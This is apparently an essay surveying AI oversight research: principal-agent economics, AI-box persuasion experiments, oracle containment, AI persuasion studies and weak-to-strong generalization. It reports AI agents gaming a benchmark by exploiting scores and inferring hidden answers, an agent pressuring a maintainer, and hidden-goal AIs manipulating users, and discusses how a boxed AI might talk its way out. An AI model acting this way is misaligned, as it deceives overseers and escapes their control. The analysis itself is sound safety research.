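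Many countries have gone for generations without a coup, although their armies could easily defeat everyone else. One reason is that an army is made up of many agents, so a few officers who want to seize power need thousands of others to join them or at least stand aside. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that most soldiers try to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another, so they do what they expect the rest to do. Plotters therefore rush to broadcasting stations to convince other soldiers that the coup will succeed. A civilian government can also win without superior force if it convinces them that the coup will fail. When officers seized Spain's parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform to order the army to defend the constitution. Commanders who had been waiting to see what others would do stayed in their barracks, and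 the coup collapsed by the next day.

Governments also try to keep their forces divided. Erica De Bruin examined the security forces of 110 countries and found that coups failed more often where rulers had armed groups outside the regular army to balance it. But creating a new armed group raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, apparently because officers resented the rival. Anyone strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to rob the people he protects. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) presents a model in which enforcers restrain each other by keeping track of reputations and punishing colleagues who fail to do their job. This works only while the enforcers remain separate parties, because clients have nobody to turn to if the enforcers can all agree to rob them.

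### Does this carry over to very capable AI?

The economist Robin Hanson finds economic research on agents reassuring about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared people would gradually lose control to systems that pursue measurable proxies for what people want or seek influence for themselves. Hanson reads this as predicting enormous agency failures. He points out that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents. Greater intelligence is not on that list. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. He expects agents' rents to grow roughly in line with the value of their work, so people would lose more but also gain more.

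His example is a 12-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable helpers. History has examples for and against this view. Henry III of England came to the throne at nine, in 1216, during a civil war. His regent, William Marshal, was one of the most formidable soldiers in Europe. Marshal won the war for him, and Henry reigned for 56 years. Edward V became king at 12, in 1483. His uncle and protector, Richard, was also very capable, and he took the crown within three months. Edward then disappeared. A more capable helper can do more to help or harm the child, depending on the helper's aims and on whether anyone else is able and willing to stop the helper.

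Carlier and Davidson (2020) conclude in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that the literature tells us little about these dangers. Christiano told them he did not think his scenario required unusually large rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence or fight people. The literature's models cover only the rents an agent extracts while working, so they leave out how it uses them afterwards.

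They also considered accidents in which an AI system does something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. Most models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument. Even when the agents in those models are perfectly rational, the principals are too, so there is no gap in intelligence between them. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's rationality was more limited than the agent's, which is too few to show that such a gap is harmless.

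A comment on Carlier and Davidson's post offers a fair defense of Hanson. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and if this regularly led to disaster, economists would have had good reason to study it. The comment adds that anyone who thinks models of such unawareness would improve the literature should produce some. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is radically different. But the experience he relies on comes from people hiring people, as when patients hire surgeons whose work they cannot judge and rely on other surgeons, courts and insurers to judge it for them.

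The main dispute is over that outside help. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, argues that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, so the reassuring results depend on institutions that can catch and punish them. Carlier and Davidson agree that most models assume enforceable contracts, but they think this is reasonable for AI systems about as intelligent as people, or where other powerful systems do the enforcing. They add that people who could not enforce their agreements with AI systems would soon notice and stop using those systems. This works only if the failures are visible and people can still switch the systems off.

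Other researchers use the literature to describe the problem rather than for reassurance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's goal to a contract that can't cover every situation. Legal scholars and economists have long studied how to deal with the same gaps in contracts between people. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) applies the principal-agent framework to teams of AI agents, which cannot fully observe one another and may deceive those overseeing them.

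A principal is in a much better position if she can replace the agent. Carlier and Davidson note that AI systems are easy to copy, which could make competition between them fierce and keep their rents low. In the shop, the first manager would have little bargaining power if a second was equally good and willing to accept less. But a company that replaces an agent with another copy of the same system does not necessarily gain a competitor, because the copies may have the same aims and blind spots. Hanson's own list also includes agents who can easily coordinate, and OpenAI's supposedly separate agents were in contact with one another during the tests of 2026.

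## From 2002: human gatekeepers and persuasive AI

Around 2000, people debating the future of AI online often proposed keeping an advanced system "in a box", meaning on a sealed computer that could affect the world only by exchanging text with its makers. They would let it out once it had convinced them that it was safe. However well the computer was sealed, someone still had to read its answers, and the usual objection was that a sufficiently intelligent machine would convince its makers it was safe even if it wasn't.

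### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, offered to test people who said that nothing a machine could type would change their minds. He played the AI, and the other person was a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper had not let the AI out by then, but both gatekeepers let it out.

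Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the second game, but says he had kept to his side of them in both. The AI's player could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking and could not ask anyone else for advice. If the gatekeeper wanted to test a cancer cure the AI had offered, the AI's player decided the result. The decision to release the AI therefore rested with one person who could not consult anyone or check the AI's claims. A real laboratory could require several people to agree, and Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try.

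*Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three later games, played after people began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeeper who lost the third of the five games later wrote of trying to be indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a strong outside motive to win. A real guard would have such a motive, but would also face temptations, since a real machine might be able to deliver what it promised.

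Neither player may reveal what happened in a game. Yudkowsky wanted to stop outsiders from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would never have worked on them. That is a fair worry, but the secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard an argument that would work on a real guard, but they may also have wanted to reward a good performance, or thought that a surprising result would make people take the risks of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky says only that he used no special trick, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The results are a reason to distrust people's predictions that they would hold firm, but they can't be used to estimate how often a guard would fail.

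Others have since played the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, says winning as the AI is a lot easier than most people assume, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing gatekeeper's account. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI side's success rate at about half and calls this surprising, because a gatekeeper can win just by saying no. If a few hours of talk broke firm commitments that often, clever prisoners would presumably talk their way out of jail fairly regularly. But the success rate is only an impression, and players are probably more likely to write about a startling defeat than about two hours of refusals.

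### One bit or free text

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a perfectly leakproof box would be pointless, because people cannot use a system without observing it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. The system could tell them about the diseases it would cure if they gave it more access. Chalmers thought a perfect box would also have to keep out information about people, because a superintelligent system could use that information to work out what would persuade them. Developers of today's language models instead train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

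Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. This assumes that some message would persuade the gatekeeper to release it, which neither he nor Yudkowsky established. Chalmers still favoured boxes for earlier and less capable systems, since an imperfect box is safer than none.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous. The danger depends a lot on how much an answer can contain.

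Suppose a drug company asks an oracle which of two compounds to test next, and the oracle can reply only "first" or "second". The company can make sure beforehand that both tests are safe, so the worst a hostile oracle can do is pick the less promising compound. If the oracle can reply in 300 words, it might suggest a compound nobody had thought of and explain how to make it. It might also mislead or frighten the chemist who reads the reply, or include a step whose purpose she does not understand.

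| Oracle's output | Information | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 bit | 2 |
| A choice from a list of 1,000 | about 10 bits | 1,000 |
| Twenty answers of yes or no | 20 bits | about 1 million |
| A reply of 300 words | about 1,700 bits | more than 10⁵⁰⁰ |

The last row uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries roughly one bit per letter. The company can prepare for two possible messages but not for 10⁵⁰⁰. Restricting the oracle to short answers makes it safer but less useful. Twenty honest yes-or-no answers could identify the best of a million compounds, but only if the company already has the list. Asking many small questions doesn't avoid the trade-off, because 1,700 one-bit answers can carry as much information as the 300-word reply. An effective limit has to cover everything the oracle transmits over time.

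Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguished physical containment from limits on information. The IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, describes his example of a machine that sends radio signals by moving electrons around in its own processors. A metal enclosure might block those signals, but it would not protect the person who reads the machine's output, whom Bostrom treated as a weak point. He still saw ways to get some use from an untrusted oracle. People can ask it for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as proofs. They can also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers, though this check is weak if the oracles share the same aims.

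AI companies have mostly chosen to let their systems exchange free text with people. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, and researchers can measure how much the chatbots' text changes users' minds.

### Model size and training

Early results suggested that bigger models would not be much more persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 short messages by 24 models on 25,982 people. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and once a model can do that, making it larger adds little persuasiveness.

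In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. They measured persuasion as the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

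| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power | +3.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o against an older one of about the same size | +3.5 |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

At that rate, raising a 10-point effect to 20 points through scale alone would take about two million times as much computing power. But companies also improve their models through later training, which produced the larger gains, so persuasion doesn't necessarily grow slowly with capability. Later training even made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A system can therefore be strong at persuasion but fairly weak at other things.

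The most successful instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than only telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across 466,769 checkable claims, 81% were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to rely on information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims. They do not seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to make up facts did not increase its effect.

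### AI against champion debaters

None of this compared AI with people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. They also recruited professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament. Most of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

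| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to debaters' length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

No individual debater, coached or not, had a larger estimated effect than the AI. The AI was also better at getting people to act. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

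The second-last row of the table is directly relevant to oracles. An unrestricted AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that a narrower channel makes a system less persuasive. But the limits cut the length of each reply by about four-fifths and its persuasive effect by less than a third, so the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared debate champion.

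People were also poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied. A gatekeeper who relies on sensing dishonesty would get little warning of false claims.

### Will persuasion level off?

The 2026 results give some support to the view that AI's persuasiveness will level off. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the best people, so its advantage seems to come from how much it says rather than from a superhuman choice of words. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12, and tripling the claims went with a gain of about four points. Tripling them again would mean more than 100 claims in roughly a quarter of an hour, which few people could follow. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues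 also suggested that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and that few people outside a paid survey will sit through a long political argument with a machine.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. This is reassuring for political opinion but less so for containment, because a guard has to give in only once, and the system may be out by the time he changes his mind.

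Short chats between strangers may also understate the influence of long acquaintance. In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. After extended conversations with it, he publicly claimed that it was sentient. *Artificial Influence* (2023) uses his case to argue that sustained one-on-one contact can create familiarity between a person and a machine. One case proves little about people in general, but Lemoine's task was to examine the system, and LaMDA was a weak model by 2026 standards. Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effects they measured.

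Opinions may be the wrong thing to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI raised the share signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A small shift in guards' opinions of a system is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse to let it out.

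### People whose job is to refuse

The participants in these experiments had no reason to resist, because they had volunteered to talk and lost nothing by changing their minds. In the 2026 experiments, they were also not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A gatekeeper, by contrast, knows that the system may try to get out, may have had training, and could lose a job by giving in. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 people and found that an AI with a hidden goal got its way in 65.4% of decisions, or 30.4% when a weaker AI privately warned the user, but these were ordinary users who expected help. The closest thing to a field test came during the AISI's tests in 2026, when an AI agent put pressure on a software maintainer and he refused.

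An average also reveals little about the rare failures that matter most. A guard who gives in once in 1,000 conversations would look incorruptible in almost any experiment but be unreliable over years of daily use. Measuring such a rate would take thousands of trials with people who had been told to refuse, preferably over weeks of contact and with models of different strengths, and research has not yet done this. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, describe the danger to human overseers as "not yet systematically studied", and the eight experts they surveyed disagreed about which situations were riskiest.

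A real guard is also less free to refuse every request than Yudkowsky's opponents were. A laboratory that wants useful work from a system will sometimes have to run its code, test the drugs it designs or give it access to more data, so the guard has to grant the good requests and refuse the bad ones. A guard who refused everything would be very hard to persuade, but the laboratory would get nothing useful from the system. Judging each request on its merits means listening to the system's reasons, which get harder to assess as the system becomes more capable than its guard.

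## From 2023: training strong models on weak labels

AI developers face a version of the guard's problem. To make a chatbot useful, they usually ask people which of its answers they prefer, then train it to give more like those. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, perhaps nobody can tell whether the code is safe to run, and training on people's judgments could teach the model their mistakes.

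In 2023, no general-purpose model was far enough ahead of people to test this directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisors and a much larger one in place of the system they supervise. In its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI asked whether this could "control strong models with weak supervisors". "Control" overstates what the experiment tests, which is whether a weak teacher can draw out abilities that a strong model already has. It doesn't test whether anyone can contain a system that resists.

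### The experiment

Burns and colleagues started with models that had only learned to predict text, a stage called pretraining. For each task they took four steps:

1. They trained a small model on questions with correct answers, which made it the weak teacher.
2. The teacher answered a new set of questions. Its answers, mistakes included, became the labels.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
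4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling on how well it could do.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or recovery for short:

recovery = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, recovery is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. Recovery would be 0 for a student that copied its teacher perfectly, and 1 for a student that did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

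A student with high recovery can still make many mistakes. With the same teacher and ceiling, a recovery of 0.8 means that the student gets 84% of questions right and about one in six wrong. Small changes in the student's score also have a large effect on recovery when the teacher and ceiling are close. If they score 88% and 90%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score changes recovery by 0.5.

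### Results by task

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and science. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move. The third, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using data from the training of ChatGPT.

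| Task | Recovery with plain training | As the student gets larger | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises | a confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 at some small gaps | falls | teaching in several small steps |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | changes little | extra pretraining on the conversations |

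On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. On reward modelling, however, the student's performance stayed close to its teacher's. That result matters more in practice because companies rely on reward modelling to train chatbots from people's preferences.

The table does not establish a general rule for what happens as the capability gap grows. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language questions but less in chess. Adding two models of intermediate size helped in chess. Each learned from the model below it and then labelled data for the one above. The same approach brought only small gains on language questions and none in reward modelling.

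The confidence term had the largest effect of anything they tried. Ordinary training pulls the student towards the teacher's label. The extra term also pulls it towards its own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no, so that the student in effect trains towards

(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's rounded answer.

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, but the student predicts that it is true. For the largest students α rose to 0.75, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student is therefore trained towards "true" even though the teacher rated the statement as probably false. α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, so the student had some time to learn the task before its own predictions began to outweigh the teacher's labels.

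With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised median recovery on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made smaller students slightly worse. This is to be expected, since the term gives more weight to the student's own predictions, which helps only if they are better than the teacher's labels.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues think that the student already has the concepts it needs. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which of these concepts the task requires. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a similar result in a mathematical model of a neural network, in which weak labels bring out the relevant feature and leave the student's other pretrained features largely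 intact.

The teacher's mistakes also have to be hard to copy. A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who knows the language cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

Burns and colleagues tested this by creating sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. The student did much better than its labels when the mistakes were random, but gained little when they followed a pattern it could easily reproduce. In the most extreme version, the researchers included the teacher's answer in every question, so the student could simply copy it. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

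It therefore matters whether copying gets easier as the student becomes more capable than its teacher. In the experiments it got harder, since larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. The forum post argues that this must eventually reverse, because a capable enough student with enough labels will work out what its teacher would say. It compares the student to a modern computer imitating an old video game console. The computer has to be far more powerful than the console to imitate it faithfully, and the student may likewise need to be far more capable than a weak teacher to imitate its every quirk.

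Students may start copying their teachers' errors sooner when the teachers are human. GPT-4's training gave it little practice at predicting a small language model's errors, but models trained on huge amounts of human writing get plenty of practice at predicting human errors. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have inflated their results. They also saw copying set in during training. In reward modelling, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have increased recovery by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

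### A guarantee for a simple case

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must do at least as well as its teacher. The task in their theorem is to predict a number, and a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. They assume three things about the student:

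- The functions it can learn form a convex set, which means that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This is true if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of the network.
- The true function is one of those it can learn.
- It finds the function in the set that fits the teacher's labels best across all the data.

They assume nothing about how the teacher reached its answers. Under these conditions,

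student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training.

The proof is short. Write *t* for the truth, *w* for the weak teacher's predictions, *s* for the student's and E for the average over the data. Then

E(*w* − *t*)² = E(*w* − *s*)² + E(*s* − *t*)² + 2E[(*w* − *s*)(*s* − *t*)].

The student *s* is already as close to *w* as it can get within its set. Because the set is convex and contains *t*, a small step from *s* towards *t* stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to *w*. If the last term were negative, such a step would bring it closer, so the last term must be zero or positive. Dropping that term shows that the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

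For example, suppose that a teacher has to price a house from two photographs and doesn't realise that they show the same house. The student does realise this, so it can only learn to give both photographs the same price. The house is really worth £200,000. In units of £10,000, the theorem works out as follows:

| Teacher's two prices | Student's price | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
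|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 22 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 21 and 23 | 22 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 22 and 22 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The student removes the part of the teacher's error that conflicts with what it has already learned and reproduces the rest. If the teacher overprices both photographs by the same amount, the student does too.

This result offers little reassurance about a growing capability gap, because the student benefits here from being unable to represent the teacher's mistakes, and a more capable student may be able to represent them. For example, a more flexible student might be able to learn a separate price for each photograph and so fit the teacher exactly. The misfit would then be zero, and the theorem would guarantee only that the student does no worse than its teacher.

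These conditions can be loosened somewhat. Charikar and colleagues allowed for limited data and for a student that can only get near the truth, which adds error terms. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, but noted that in most practical cases the strong model's functions may not form a convex set. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proved a similar guarantee with a reversed version of the usual training loss. They also proved that a student whose predictions end up close to its teacher's cannot be much better than its teacher. Training on weak labels brings the two sets of predictions closer together, so it partly limits the improvement it is meant to produce.

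### What pretraining contributes

If the student's advantage comes from what it already knows, a student that knows very little should have no advantage. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with two families of open models whose developers had saved copies throughout pretraining. They trained each of 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 copies of OLMo-7B on labels from a model with about a billion parameters, then tested how well each copy predicted which replies people would find helpful or harmless.

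At about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student failed to beat its teacher. These checkpoints cover only about the first 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved copies very often at the start. At later checkpoints, the students overtook their teachers and kept improving for a while before levelling off. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition. The onset is early and fairly abrupt compared with the whole of pretraining, but they describe the improvement that follows as progressive. Students were also more likely to succeed when a simple classifier could easily read the relevant concept from their internal states.

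In the mathematical model that accompanies these tests, a student that starts from random settings learns almost nothing from limited data, even if every label is correct. A pretrained student starts close enough to the truth for imperfect labels to improve it, until the teacher's bias stops further progress.

The dependence on pretraining may limit how far the method can go. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included people's answers to questions much like those in the language tests, but no such answers exist for problems that people cannot solve. According to the forum post, the best performance found in the pretraining data is probably a rough upper limit. Burns and colleagues have some evidence that a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining on examples of the task. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a newer vision model that had learned from pictures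 without any labels. AlexNet got 56.6% right and the student 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a recovery of 0.42. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the result may not extend to knowledge that no person has.

Generalizing from problems a teacher can label to problems it cannot is hard even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

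### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, reproduced the basic effect. It had Qwen1.5 0.5B teach Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The student beat its teacher on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. On another four, every model was nearly perfect.

Improving on plain training proved harder. EleutherAI tried having the student relabel the data and train a fresh copy of itself, changing the loss, and filtering out suspicious labels, and none of these helped consistently. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be chance. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who found large benefits only when the gap between supervisor and student was much larger. Still, it means their most impressive number depends on a technique whose value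 varies a great deal with the models and the task.

Most of these studies train one skill at a time, but a general-purpose model needs many. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained students on eight datasets together, covering skills such as arithmetic, planning and logical reasoning. This worked about as well as training each skill separately. Replacing the labels for one skill with worse ones from a smaller teacher, or removing a skill altogether, had little effect on the others.

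This independence keeps one bad teacher from ruining every skill, but it also means that good supervision of one skill may do little for another. For example, supervising a model's arithmetic well probably won't make up for supervising its judgements about safety badly. Zhou and colleagues also found that students got worse when they trained on their own labels, apparently because the students were overconfident and their own data was less varied than the weak teacher's.

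### When models make the same mistakes

A weak teacher can give a student knowledge that the student lacks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students began with an average of 75.1% of answers right, below their teachers' 79.2%, because the smaller teachers had already trained for the task. After learning from the teachers, the students reached 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%.

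Goel and colleagues then looked at the questions where the teacher and the ceiling model disagreed. When only the ceiling model was right, the student got 71.9% right, and those answers must have come from its own knowledge because the teacher had them wrong. When only the teacher was right, the student got 42.2% right, so it had learned something from the teacher that training on correct answers had failed to bring out. A student that combined all of the two models' knowledge would have reached 89.2%, well above the supposed ceiling. Students also gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

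But such teachers may be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Similar mistakes make a second opinion less valuable. Suppose that two AI reviewers each overlook 10% of dangerous flaws in software. If their failures are independent, both overlook the same flaw 1% of the time, and the reviewers give the same verdict 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, then both overlook 5.5% of flaws. A common measure of similarity, which Goel and colleagues extend, compares this extra agreement with the most there could be:

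(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

At a moderate score of 0.5, joint failures are more than five times as common. This also weakens the case for questioning several untrusted systems and comparing their answers, because the systems may agree on something false without colluding.

AI judges were also biased towards models that resembled them. When Qwen2.5-72B marked answers without an answer key, it rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, at 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, their real scores were 41% and 51%. All nine judges in the study showed this kind of bias.

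These results come from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, and Goel and colleagues could not show what causes the trend. If the trend has continued, newer AI supervisors will be more accurate on average but less useful as checks on one another. People might then be valuable as teachers because they make different mistakes from models, at least until models learn to predict those mistakes.

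### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving the research problem to AI. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which chat replies people prefer, the kind of task that had produced the worst results in the 2023 experiments. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and achieved a recovery of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

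One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and weighs the label against the student's own prediction. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and labels reply B as better, while the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are then 9:1 × 3:7 = 27:7, a probability of 79%, so the student trains mostly towards A. If the student had given A only a 55% chance, the combined probability would be 34%, and it would train mostly towards B.

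The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so they were in effect choosing methods to suit the test. Some also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others ran code to see whether it worked, although the task was to predict this, or used the scores to work out hidden answers. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but new tricks appeared after they blocked the old ones.

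Trials on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, after some retuning, had a recovery of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding result was about double what people had achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. The agents had therefore found methods that worked beyond one dataset, though some generalized better than others.

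The gains did not carry over when Wen and colleagues tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. The method depends on the student model having fairly strong preferences of its own, and Sonnet's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking the model would have brought out stronger ones. One trial of one method does not show whether the approach works at that scale.

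The agents' success also depended on having a score to aim at. That score was recovery, which can't be calculated without correct answers, and nobody has those for the problems that motivate this research. Similar agents have since done well on other problems that have a score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used them in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure.

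### Students with something to hide

The students in these experiments made mistakes because the labels were poor or because they had not learned enough, not because they were trying to mislead their teachers. A system with aims of its own might understand what its supervisors want and still give them something else, so a method for drawing out knowledge from a cooperative model may fail on such a system.

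Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes that models fresh from pretraining will be very knowledgeable but have no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to deceive anybody. Developers could draw out such a model's knowledge of, say, whether a piece of code is dangerous, and use it to train and check systems that do pursue goals. They would have to do this only for a moderately superhuman model, perhaps one with 10,000 times the effective computing power of its supervisor. That model would then help them align the next one.

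This answer is reasonable but limited. It is easier to question a system before it has anything to hide, but Burns and colleagues do not claim that the assumption is true by default, and a high recovery in tests like theirs cannot confirm it. The plan also works best if most of what a model knows comes from pretraining. If the important skills come from later training in which the model pursues goals, developers will have to elicit them from a system that may already have reasons to resist.

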